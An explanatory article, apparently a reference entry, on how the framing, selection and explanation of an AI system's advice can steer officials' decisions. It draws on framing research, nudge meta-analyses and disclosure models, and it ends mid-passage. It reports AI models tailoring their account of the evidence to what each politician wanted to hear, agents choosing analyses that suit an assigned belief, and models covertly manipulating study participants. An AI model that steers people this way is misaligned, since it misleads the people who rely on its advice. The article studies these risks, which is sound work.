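# Framing and Explanation Constraints on AI Recommendations to Human Decision-Makers

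## What are framing and explanation constraints on AI advice?

Framing and explanation constraints are rules on how an AI system may present advice to a person making a decision. A *framing constraint* governs how the system words, orders and emphasizes options and facts, and which ones it must include. An *explanation constraint* governs the reasons the system gives for its advice. It might require reasons that the person can check, or reasons on both sides. Such rules are still needed when advice is checked for errors, because an adviser can steer a decision using only true statements.

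### Two true memos

Take an invented case. An official must decide whether to fund a screening programme for a disease. Without screening, 5 people in 1,000 die of the disease over ten years. With screening, 4 do. Screening also gives 100 people in 1,000 a false alarm, meaning a worrying result and further tests for somebody who turns out not to have the disease. The official asks an AI system for a short memo, and the system could write this:

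> Screening cuts deaths from this disease by 20 per cent. For every 100,000 people screened, 100 fewer will die of it within ten years. Nine in ten participants never have a false alarm. I recommend funding the programme.

Or it could write this:

> For 999 participants in 1,000, screening makes no difference to whether they die of this disease. Over ten years, it raises the share who do not die of the disease from 99.5 to 99.6 per cent. For each death prevented, 100 people without the disease get an alarming result. The recommendation is not to fund the programme.

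Both memos are true, and every number in them comes from the same three figures.

Some of the difference is only in the wording. *Equivalence framing* means describing the same fact in different but logically equivalent ways. "Nine in ten never have a false alarm" is equivalent to "one in ten has one", and a fall in deaths from 5 to 4 per 1,000 is equivalent to a rise from 99.5% to 99.6% in the share of people who avoid that cause of death. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives the example of 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Experiments since the early 1980s have shown that people choose differently depending on which equivalent description they see.

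A reader who sees only the 20 per cent figure cannot work back to the 5 and the 4, because a fall from 500 deaths to 400 is also a 20 per cent cut. The framing is more misleading when the writer uses one scale for benefits and another for harms. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* describes a leaflet on hormone replacement therapy that gave the drop in colon cancer risk as 50 per cent and the rise in breast cancer risk as six in a thousand. The drop in colon cancer helped fewer women than the rise in breast cancer harmed, though most readers would conclude from those figures that the benefit was larger.

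The memos differ mostly, though, in *emphasis framing*, which means giving some true considerations more prominence than others. One memo is mainly about deaths, and the other is mainly about how rarely screening helps and how often it frightens people. According to Druckman, emphasis frames direct the reader to different considerations rather than making the same statement in two ways. Order is mostly a form of emphasis framing too, since what comes first can change what the reader has in mind while reading the rest.

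Any summary of evidence emphasises some facts over others. *Selective emphasis* is the narrower case in which the emphasis favours one option, by stressing, omitting or playing down true facts. Omission is the hardest of these to notice. The German Harding Center for Risk Literacy's *Early detection of breast cancer by mammography screening* (2024), a one-page fact box, has real figures very close to the invented ones: over about 11 years, 5 in 1,000 women died of breast cancer without screening and 4 with it, and 100 had false alarms. Two more rows show that 22 per 1,000 in each group died of cancer of any type, and that 5 in 1,000 women had all or part of a breast removed unnecessarily for a non-progressive cancer. A writer could drop both rows without stating anything false, and a reader who had never seen the box would not know they were missing.

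The last line of each memo is *prescriptive advice*, which names the action to take. Without that line, each memo would be *descriptive advice*, which reports facts, flags or risks and leaves the person to decide what to do. The official would probably still have little doubt about which action either shortened memo supports.

When the recommendation stays in the memo, the sentences before it serve as its *explanation*, the reasons the AI gives for its advice. Suppose a maker of screening equipment pays for the system and has instructed it to favour screening. The 100 prevented deaths are still real and a decent reason to fund the programme, but the instruction is why the memo recommends it. A *faithful explanation* reports what produced the recommendation, so here it would have to mention the instruction.

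The official can't necessarily catch the bad memo by working out the right answer, because there may not be one. Whether preventing one death is worth 100 false alarms and the money depends on what the official, or the public, cares about. A decision like this, with several defensible answers, is a *preference-sensitive decision*. An adviser's tendency to favour one of those answers is its *lean*. Researchers who study AI advice often measure *overreliance*, which means accepting the advice when it is wrong. That measure can miss a lean in a preference-sensitive decision, because neither memo recommends anything wrong.

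### Whose decision, and whose lean

The official signs the decision whichever memo arrives, but if the memo settled the matter, the signature is a formality. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) quotes a 1964 passage in which the philosopher B. J. Diggs raises this worry. Diggs says that someone who sets out to persuade, and not only to advise, has in effect already made the other person's decision and is now seeking agreement to it.

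Officials already work this way, at least some of the time. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, recounts an interview in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he often spent an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot. In response to a freedom of information request, however, the ministry said he had not used chatbots as minister at all. Government guidance tends to ask for a "human in the loop", but AlgorithmWatch points out that skimming and approving AI output technically meets that demand.

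In one of the group's small tests, a model answered two emails about AI regulation, both asking what the evidence most strongly supported. It told the office of a centre-left politician, worried about market concentration, that the evidence favoured strong regulation. It told the office of a centre-right politician, worried about compliance costs, that the evidence favoured caution about regulation. It gave both answers with medium confidence. The emails differed in their stated worries as well as in party, so the test cannot show which difference changed the answer, and in other cases similar changes had no such effect. Still, the model's account of the evidence shouldn't depend on who is asking. This was a rough *swap test*, which exchanges the options or sides and checks whether the AI treats them alike.

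The most obvious source of a lean in AI advice is an operator, the company or agency that deploys the model, with a financial stake in the choice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI conversations or deploy AI sales agents. In a randomised shopping experiment summarised in The Commonplace's *Weekly Research Digest* (2026), a conversational interface tripled sponsored choices, and simple labels did not cancel the effect.

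A developer can also make a model more persuasive during training. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a British study of 19 models in which fine-tuning for persuasion affected persuasiveness more than model size did.

The lean may also be unintended. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, where people rate answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may reward models for manipulating users. Raters may prefer a confident, one-sided memo to one that leaves them undecided.

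A lean can also affect the figures before the system starts writing. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now analyze data as well as summarize it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned agents opposing prior beliefs and gave them the same data and the same question, in fields from public health to political science. The agents reported different and often opposing conclusions, partly because, after exploring the data, they tended to pick the final analysis that suited their assigned belief. Because the experimenters supplied those beliefs, the result shows how a lean can affect an analysis, not how often agents have one. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to the ordinary case. It kept the numbers fixed, changed what they were supposed to be about, and found that agents in some settings behaved like motivated reasoners.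 It adds that a user cannot easily anticipate what an agent believes. If the official's AI system had also estimated the "5 to 4", no rule about the memo's wording would correct a lean in that estimate.

One AI model can also serve hundreds of offices, so a slant in its advice can spread further than that of a human adviser, who affects only one. AlgorithmWatch warns that when officials appear to agree, this may only reflect similar answers from chatbots.

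### Persuasion and manipulation

A simpler constraint would be a single rule that an AI may persuade but not manipulate. For Simon, persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process through deception. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes that manipulation often works covertly and bypasses deliberate scrutiny. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as using relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

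The memo in favour of screening seems to be partly persuasion and partly manipulation by that test. Every sentence in it states a relevant fact that the official can inspect. But the 20 per cent figure impresses people partly because they mistake a large percentage for a large effect, and the official cannot inspect the baseline because the memo leaves it out.

Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry revised in March 2026, groups the main accounts into three families and finds trouble with each:

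- Manipulation bypasses reason. If that means hidden influence, the account fits framing effects well but misses nagging and guilt trips, which the target notices perfectly well. If it means any non-rational influence, it also takes in graphic warnings about smoking, or dressing up for an interview.
- Manipulation is trickery: it induces a false belief, an unfitting emotion or misplaced attention. That might catch both memos, provided somebody can say how much attention a false alarm deserves. It has difficulty with peer pressure.
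- Manipulation is pressure short of coercion. That handles peer pressure and lets both memos go, since neither attaches any cost to refusing.

Breakey argues that a persuader can manipulate someone while saying only true things. In what Breakey calls "rational manipulation", a persuader argues sincerely for a conclusion but deliberately leaves out a true fact that the listener might count against it, for fear that the fact will mislead, when the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Burying the fact in fine print for the same purpose also counts, but putting the strongest evidence first does not. Breakey accepts lack of time or space as a limited excuse, but not in a long discussion. An AI system has less of this excuse than a human adviser because it can add a line with almost no effort, though the official still has limited time to read.

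This is the most useful of these definitions for advice in which every statement is true, but it depends on what the persuader knows and intends.

A slant that comes from training may be unintentional, but the official reads the same memo whether or not the slant was intended. Druckman also notes that showing a frame manipulated someone requires knowing what that person would have preferred with unbiased information, which often nobody can specify. Specifying it is even harder when the decision is preference-sensitive.

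Deliberately choosing a framing can be manipulative even when some framing is inevitable. A surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, and some defenders of "nudges" (subtle, non-coercive influences on choice) conclude that choosing the order on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

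Even inspection has limits, because few people will check every reason in an answer that gives thirty facts. In the research that Simon describes, the models that packed the most facts into their answers were the most persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to measure manipulation. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they gave a model a covert goal and either told it to use manipulative cues or left the method open. They counted the cues, which they treat as a harm in the process, and separately measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm in the outcome. The two measures did not consistently go together. They called the second one "persuasive efficacy" because the honest parts of the conversation could have changed a participant's mind as easily as the manipulative parts.

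### Content, form and process

A bare ban on manipulation would therefore leave a regulator or a hospital arguing about intentions and hypothetical preferences. It is easier to write rules about things that somebody can observe, and such rules come in three kinds:

- *Content constraints* say what must appear, such as the death rates with and without screening and the number of false alarms.
- *Form constraints* govern wording, order and length, for example by requiring every benefit and harm as a count per 1,000 people.
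- *Process constraints* govern who presents the advice and when the person commits to a view, for example by having the official write down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Explanation constraints can concern content, such as a rule that the AI must give the best reason against its own recommendation; form, such as a limit on the length of its reasons; or process, such as a rule that the official sees those reasons only on request.

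Each kind of rule leaves gaps that another has to fill. Under a content rule alone, the writer of the memo in favour of screening could still open with the 20 per cent and put the 5 and the 4 at the bottom. A form rule would prevent that, but somebody still has to decide whether deaths or false alarms come first, and no order is obviously neutral. A process rule can avoid the ordering problem by requiring that the official receive both memos, or be asked in advance how many false alarms one prevented death would justify. It also needs the official's cooperation. A developer can train a model to print the death rates every time, but only the official's office can make sure that the official reached a provisional decision before the memo existed.

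## How much does the wording of the same facts change people's decisions?

The two screening memos matter only if officials who read different ones would decide differently. Decades of experiments without AI suggest that some would, though how many depends on what is changed and in what setting. When people answer a hypothetical question, describing an outcome as deaths instead of lives saved can change the choices of about a quarter of them. In government field trials, a redesigned letter or reminder typically changes what one or two people in a hundred do.

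### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the best-known demonstration. Students were asked to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. A second group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

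They explained it with *prospect theory*, their model of how people choose under risk. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. In prospect theory, people instead value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life or dollar counts for less the further it is from that point. They also replace the probability *p* with a decision weight π(*p*), which is higher than *p* for small probabilities and lower than *p* for moderate and large ones. A gamble with a chance *p* of outcome *x* and a chance *q* of outcome *y* is then worth π(*p*)*v*(*x*) + π(*q*)*v*(*y*), where *v* gives the value of each outcome relative to the reference point.

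A square-root curve, chosen only for illustration and applied with unadjusted probabilities, shows how this reverses the choice. Saving 200 people for certain scores √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 scores a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the sure option is better. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths score −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores about −16.3, so the gamble is less bad. In prospect theory, people also feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but that would multiply both loss scores by the same factor and not change their order. The reversal comes mainly from the bend in the curve and partly from the decision weights.

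Wording can also make partial protection look complete. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people about a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when told it worked in half of cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains.

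The framing effect in the disease problem replicates at about half its original size. Researchers usually report such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. When opinion is fairly evenly split, a *d* of 0.6 is a gap of about 25 percentage points, and 0.3 is about 13. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reran the problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found a *d* of about 0.6, against 1.1 in the original. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 136 papers with more varied designs and found a *d* of about 0.3. Framing clearly affects people's choices, but researchers disagree about why. Some argue that a frame carries information, so responding to it need not be a mistake.

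Most of these choices had no consequences for the people making them, but a field experiment by Hershfield, Shu and Benartzi (2020), *Temporal Reframing and Participation in a Savings Program*, involved real money. About 30% of new users of a savings app signed up for a recurring deposit described as $5 a day, and about 7% for the same deposit described as $150 a month. This effect is much larger than most field studies find, and signing up took only a moment.

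### Treatments and risk figures

The evidence closest to the screening memo comes from medicine. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) gave 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians statistics on two treatments for lung cancer and asked them to imagine that they had the disease. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reproduces the wording. In the survival version, 90 of 100 people live through surgery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. The figures for radiation therapy are 100, 77 and 22. The mortality version gives the same outcomes as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

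The share preferring radiation to surgery rose from 18% in the survival version to 44% in the mortality version. Surgery's main drawback is the risk of immediate death, and people seem more impressed by a cut in that risk from 10% to zero than by a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients. But the physicians answered as if they were patients themselves, so the result doesn't show how they would respond when advising someone else.

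McNeil and colleagues also varied parts of the description other than the survival and mortality wording. Participants chose surgery more often when the description named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when it gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each date. A framing constraint that required both survival and mortality rates would therefore still leave open whether to report life expectancy, which favours surgery.

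The choice between relative and absolute risk matters at least as much for the memo, whose "20 per cent" is a relative reduction. The absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points. The Cochrane review *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) pooled 35 studies of such choices. Relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by about 0.66 standard deviations, but readers understood the two about equally well. Readers understood counts such as "5 in 1,000" better than percentages, which supports a form constraint that requires counts.

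Health professionals and consumers responded alike in that review. Covey's earlier review, *A Meta-analysis of the Effects of Presenting Treatment Benefits in Different Formats* (2007), also found that people rated treatments more favourably when they read relative reductions, though the size of the effect varied a lot between studies. Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality, but none of their comparisons measured what people went on to do, and none of the studies involved policymakers.

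### Defaults, order and anchors

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. A meta-analysis of 58 default studies found an average *d* of 0.68, which is large for this field. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives 0.58 from 14 estimates, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. But 17% of default studies in one meta-analysis found no effect and 3.5% found the reverse, according to Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*. They also describe an experiment that tested the same default on 11 groups of participants and found effects from about 0.2 to 0.9.

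In one study, mailing people a ready-made colonoscopy appointment led to lower attendance than letting them book their own. The appointment wasn't strictly a default, because somebody who ignored the letter wouldn't get a colonoscopy. Similarly, an AI recommendation is a default only when the office will act on it if nobody objects.

Order effects are usually smaller, and they depend on how much the reader already knows or cares. California sets the order of names on its ballots by random draw, which Ho and Imai (2008) used as a natural experiment in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order*. Being listed first had no detectable effect on major-party candidates' vote share in general elections, but raised it by one to three percentage points in primaries, where voters can't go by party.

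Experts skim lists too. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an effectively random order. Readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper at the top. This is probably a closer comparison than a ballot for an AI system that lists options or studies, because a busy official may read only the first few lines.

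An *anchor* is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students inspect a house and estimate its value. Everyone got the same information except for the listing price. When the listing price was $65,900, the agents' average appraisal was $67,811, and when it was $83,900, their average was $75,190. The difference between the agents' averages was 41% of the difference between the listing prices, and for the students it was 48%.

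Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that the students admitted the listing price had influenced them. The real estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment. This is a problem for any rule that relies on people to report when advice has swayed them.

A listing price is at least some evidence of what a house is worth, so the agents weren't obviously wrong to move towards it. But experts can also be swayed by numbers that carry no relevant information. In an experiment that Requarth also mentions, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and those who rolled higher numbers chose longer sentences. Studies of experts are mostly small, but the basic anchoring effect is among the most reliably replicated in psychology.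 Klein and colleagues tested four anchoring questions in their replication project, and all four produced an effect size (*d*) above 1.

### The dispute over average effects

These effects all count as nudges, which researchers also call *choice architecture*. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Two groups soon reanalysed the same data and got averages close to zero.

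Both groups blamed publication bias. If researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures, the average of the published results will be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged several statistical models of this bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections.

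| Estimate of the average nudge effect | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, published effects without correction | 0.43 |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected, using only the most precise result from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues (2022), three corrections | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |
| Preregistered studies only, reported by Szaszi and colleagues (2025) | 0.23 |

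The preregistered studies are informative because their researchers committed to a design and analysis before seeing the results, which left less room to search for a positive finding. But that estimate isn't corrected for unpublished studies, so it could still be too high.

Maier and colleagues also split the data by type of nudge. Information nudges, such as rewording or simplifying facts, had a corrected average effect of 0.00, with strong evidence against any average effect. Structure nudges, which include defaults, had a corrected average of 0.12, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether their average was above zero. This seems to weaken the case for framing constraints, since the category closest to wording had the lowest average effect.

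But individual nudges can still have effects when the average is zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the correction models get an average near zero by assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, so this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. That may be true, but the same data would also fit a lopsided pattern in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

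Replication Index then calculates that even in the corrected models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages mostly reflect how widely the effects vary. For any bell curve centred on zero, the average of the positive half is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, and the two models have standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.5. The averages don't help identify beforehand which nudges will work.

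Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, reject the average, whether or not it is corrected for publication bias. The largest food effect, a *d* of 3.08, comes from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when the cafeteria served them more pasta. One of the researchers on that study told them that it involved no nudging. The most negative food effect comes from a menu that put vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The experimenters had expected this to reduce demand, so the result could equally count as a success. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn are right that nobody should use an average of such different studies to forecast the effect of a memo's wording. But their objection doesn't remove the publication bias, and it applies equally to anyone who cites the 0.43.

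The most useful evidence doesn't depend on journals. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full record of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two government "nudge units" in the US. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges in academic journals raised take-up of the target behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those in the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and small academic studies. The 1.4-point average is still clearly above zero, and it excludes true defaults.

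*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in a broader analysis. Across 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other interventions, the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction.

Defaults have the strongest support, and even Szaszi and colleagues (2022) exempt them from their scepticism. The evidence for gain-loss framing and anchoring also holds up, because the large replications reported their results whether or not the effects appeared. There is also fairly good evidence that relative risk figures are persuasive. The evidence does not support the idea that small changes to a message reliably produce large changes in behaviour.

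The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A person who gets a reworded tax letter has to open it, remember it and then pay, while a participant in the disease experiment reads two sentences and ticks a box. An official with a one-page memo is probably somewhere in between. The official may decide soon after reading, as in the experiment, but also has colleagues, a budget and perhaps a settled view.

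### What weakens framing effects

Seeing both versions helps when it makes clear that they describe the same thing. The clearest evidence comes from a different problem in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, in which participants made two decisions together. In the first, most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both of these choices were in effect choosing a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When a new group saw the options already combined, all 86 people chose the better one.

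People rarely convert one frame into the other themselves, even when it is easy. Real payoffs didn't fix the error. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were just as susceptible to framing as others when they saw only one frame, and were more consistent only when they saw both. So requiring the AI to print survival and mortality side by side has better support than telling readers to think carefully.

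Showing people both versions doesn't make their answers free of framing. In *Evaluating Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave some participants both descriptions of the disease programmes, and their choices fell between those of the groups that saw only one. Showing both also works best for equivalence framing, where the other version is easy to write, as when 90% survival is restated as 10% mortality. It is harder to do for a memo that stresses deaths over false alarms, because someone has to choose among many possible counterparts.

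The evidence on giving reasons is weaker. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing Effect Debiasing in Medical Decision Making*, had students list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing, and the framing effect disappeared. The study had only 102 participants, and LeBoeuf and Shafir's results give some reason to doubt that extra thought is enough when a person has seen only one frame. It may matter whether people must write down the case against an option or can simply justify the one they already like.

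Expertise offers little reliable protection against these effects. The evidence here is stronger because it comes from several fields. Physicians' choices shifted as much as patients' in the lung cancer study, health professionals found relative risks as persuasive as consumers did, and the estate agents followed the listing price. Nudges can also change what experts do at work. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled 37 studies that nudged clinicians to talk with patients about what they wanted from treatment, and the odds of such a conversation roughly quadrupled. That figure is uncertain because the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a drop in the odds to a 47-fold rise, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

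Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, seems to reduce the effect of equivalence framing. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, asked people to rate students' work from exam scores given as either the percentage correct or the percentage incorrect. The framing had a larger effect on the less numerate participants, presumably because the others were more likely to convert 74% correct into 26% incorrect. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that taking a statistics course would reduce the effect. Even numerate readers can't recover a figure that the writer left out, such as the death rates behind the memo's 20 per cent.

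## Can an adviser that says only true things still steer a decision?

An adviser that says only true things can still steer a decision, even when the reader knows what the adviser wants and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The adviser can choose which questions to investigate or which findings to show. Economists have built simple mathematical models of both choices. In most of them, a *sender* who has information, or can get it, wants a *receiver* to act in a particular way. These models separate the effect of selecting evidence from the effect of wording, because their receivers respond only to the evidence.

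### Three findings out of ten

In another invented case, ten findings bear on whether option A is better than option B. Each finding has a 60% chance of favouring A if A is better, and a 40% chance if B is better. The findings are independent, and the reader starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be better. An adviser steering the reader towards A shows three findings, all real and all favouring A.

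What the reader should conclude depends on how those three findings got onto the page. By Bayes's rule, the reader should multiply the starting odds, here 1 to 1, by the chance of seeing this evidence if A is better, divided by the chance of seeing it if B is better. For three findings taken at random, that ratio is

0.6³ / 0.4³ = 0.216 / 0.064 = 3.375.

Odds of 3.375 to 1 are a probability of 3.375 / 4.375, or about 77%, that A is better.

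A reader who knows that the adviser picked the findings learns only that at least three of the ten favour A. That is likely whichever option is better. The chance of fewer than three is

- 0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ + 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.012 if A is better, and
- 0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.167 if B is better.

The adviser can therefore find three results that favour A 98.8% of the time if A is better and 83.3% of the time if B is. The ratio is about 1.19, so the reader should put the probability that A is better at about 54%.

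Now suppose that only three of the ten favoured A. On the full evidence the ratio is

(0.6³ × 0.4⁷) / (0.4³ × 0.6⁷) = (0.4 / 0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.198,

which puts A at about 16%. The trusting reader is at 77%, and no sentence in the memo is false.

A rule requiring the adviser to report all the counts would close this gap by adding one line saying that three findings favour A and seven favour B. Every finding in this example carries the same weight, so the reader would get to 16% without reading the other seven. If six findings had favoured A and four had favoured B, the counts would have taken the reader to 69%.

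Scepticism is a poor substitute for the counts. The sceptic, at 54%, avoids overconfidence but still can't tell a case with three favourable findings from a case with eight. A reader who chooses whichever option looks more likely to be better, and tosses a coin if they tie, picks the better option about 73% of the time with the counts and about 58% of the time with three hand-picked findings. The sceptic and the trusting reader both get 58%, because both choose A whenever they see three findings in its favour. Their choices would differ only if A needed more than a slight edge, for example because it cost more.

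Counts of findings work less well outside the example because real findings differ in size and quality. Seven weak studies may deserve less weight than three strong ones. Someone also has to decide what qualifies as a separate finding.

### Why a sceptical reader can force disclosure

If the adviser can show as many findings as it likes, a sceptical reader can do much better than 54%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who wants to sell as much as possible to a buyer who doesn't know how good the product is. The salesman may conceal or be vague about what he knows, but may not misreport it. Milgrom shows that in equilibrium, when each side responds sensibly to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

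The result is called *unravelling*, and a product with a quality grade from 1 to 5 shows how it works. If all five grades are equally likely and every seller stays silent, buyers expect a 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their grade, so they do. Silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, so buyers who hear nothing expect a 2. Sellers with a 3 therefore show their grade too, which lowers the expectation to 1.5. Sellers with a 2 then show theirs, and buyers take silence to mean a 1.

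Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so her estimates can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must match the facts in every case.

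The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer can infer that it doesn't exceed it by much, because otherwise the salesman would have given the figure.

If the adviser in the ten-findings case could have shown more than three findings but didn't, a reader who knows that ten exist should infer that the other seven favour B, which gives 16%. The 54% is right only if something other than the adviser's choice limited the memo to three. Milgrom also covers that case, with a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

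Unravelling needs several conditions that a person reading an AI memo may not have:

- The reader has to know that something is missing. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that there is no more. An official who doesn't know whether six studies exist or sixty can't hold the missing ones against the adviser.
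- Disclosure has to be cheap enough. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists cost among the standard reasons for failure, along with facts that the sender can only partly verify. Small costs do little harm. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), where managers report to investors, full disclosure remains an equilibrium as long as the cost never exceeds the value implied by the worst possible news.
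- Better news has to produce a better result for the sender. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses earlier work in which this breaks down because the receiver's choices come in steps. If an official funds any programme with an expected grade of at least 3, and every adviser is silent, the official expects a 3 and funds them all. An adviser with a 5 gains nothing by showing it, so the unravelling never starts.
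- The reader has to know which way the adviser leans, because otherwise it is unclear what a gap in the memo is hiding.

The condition about steps is probably the most awkward for official decisions, many of which are yes or no.

### Readers who are not sceptical enough

Even when all these conditions hold, the reader still has to draw the inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers assumed the withheld information was better than it was, so senders benefited from withholding it.

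Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. The senders had correctly judged that receivers would be less suspicious than the theory requires, so their withholding was not a failure to understand the theory.

The receivers made this mistake when they had no repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to interpret silence if they keep finding out what the sender withheld. An official rarely learns which studies a memo left out, whether or not the programme goes ahead. Receivers in the laboratory game also know that the sender has one piece of information, whereas an official reading a fluent page of advice may not notice that anything is missing. The official's inference is therefore probably harder than the one that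 many of these receivers failed to make.

### The prosecutor's investigation

An adviser required to report every result can still steer a decision if it also decides what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence. The model assumes that she also convicts when the two are equally likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty.

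The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows exactly what he chose.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with something in between, a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and the test flags all of them. It also flags 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge sees 60 flagged defendants, knows that half of them are guilty, and convicts them all. In symbols,

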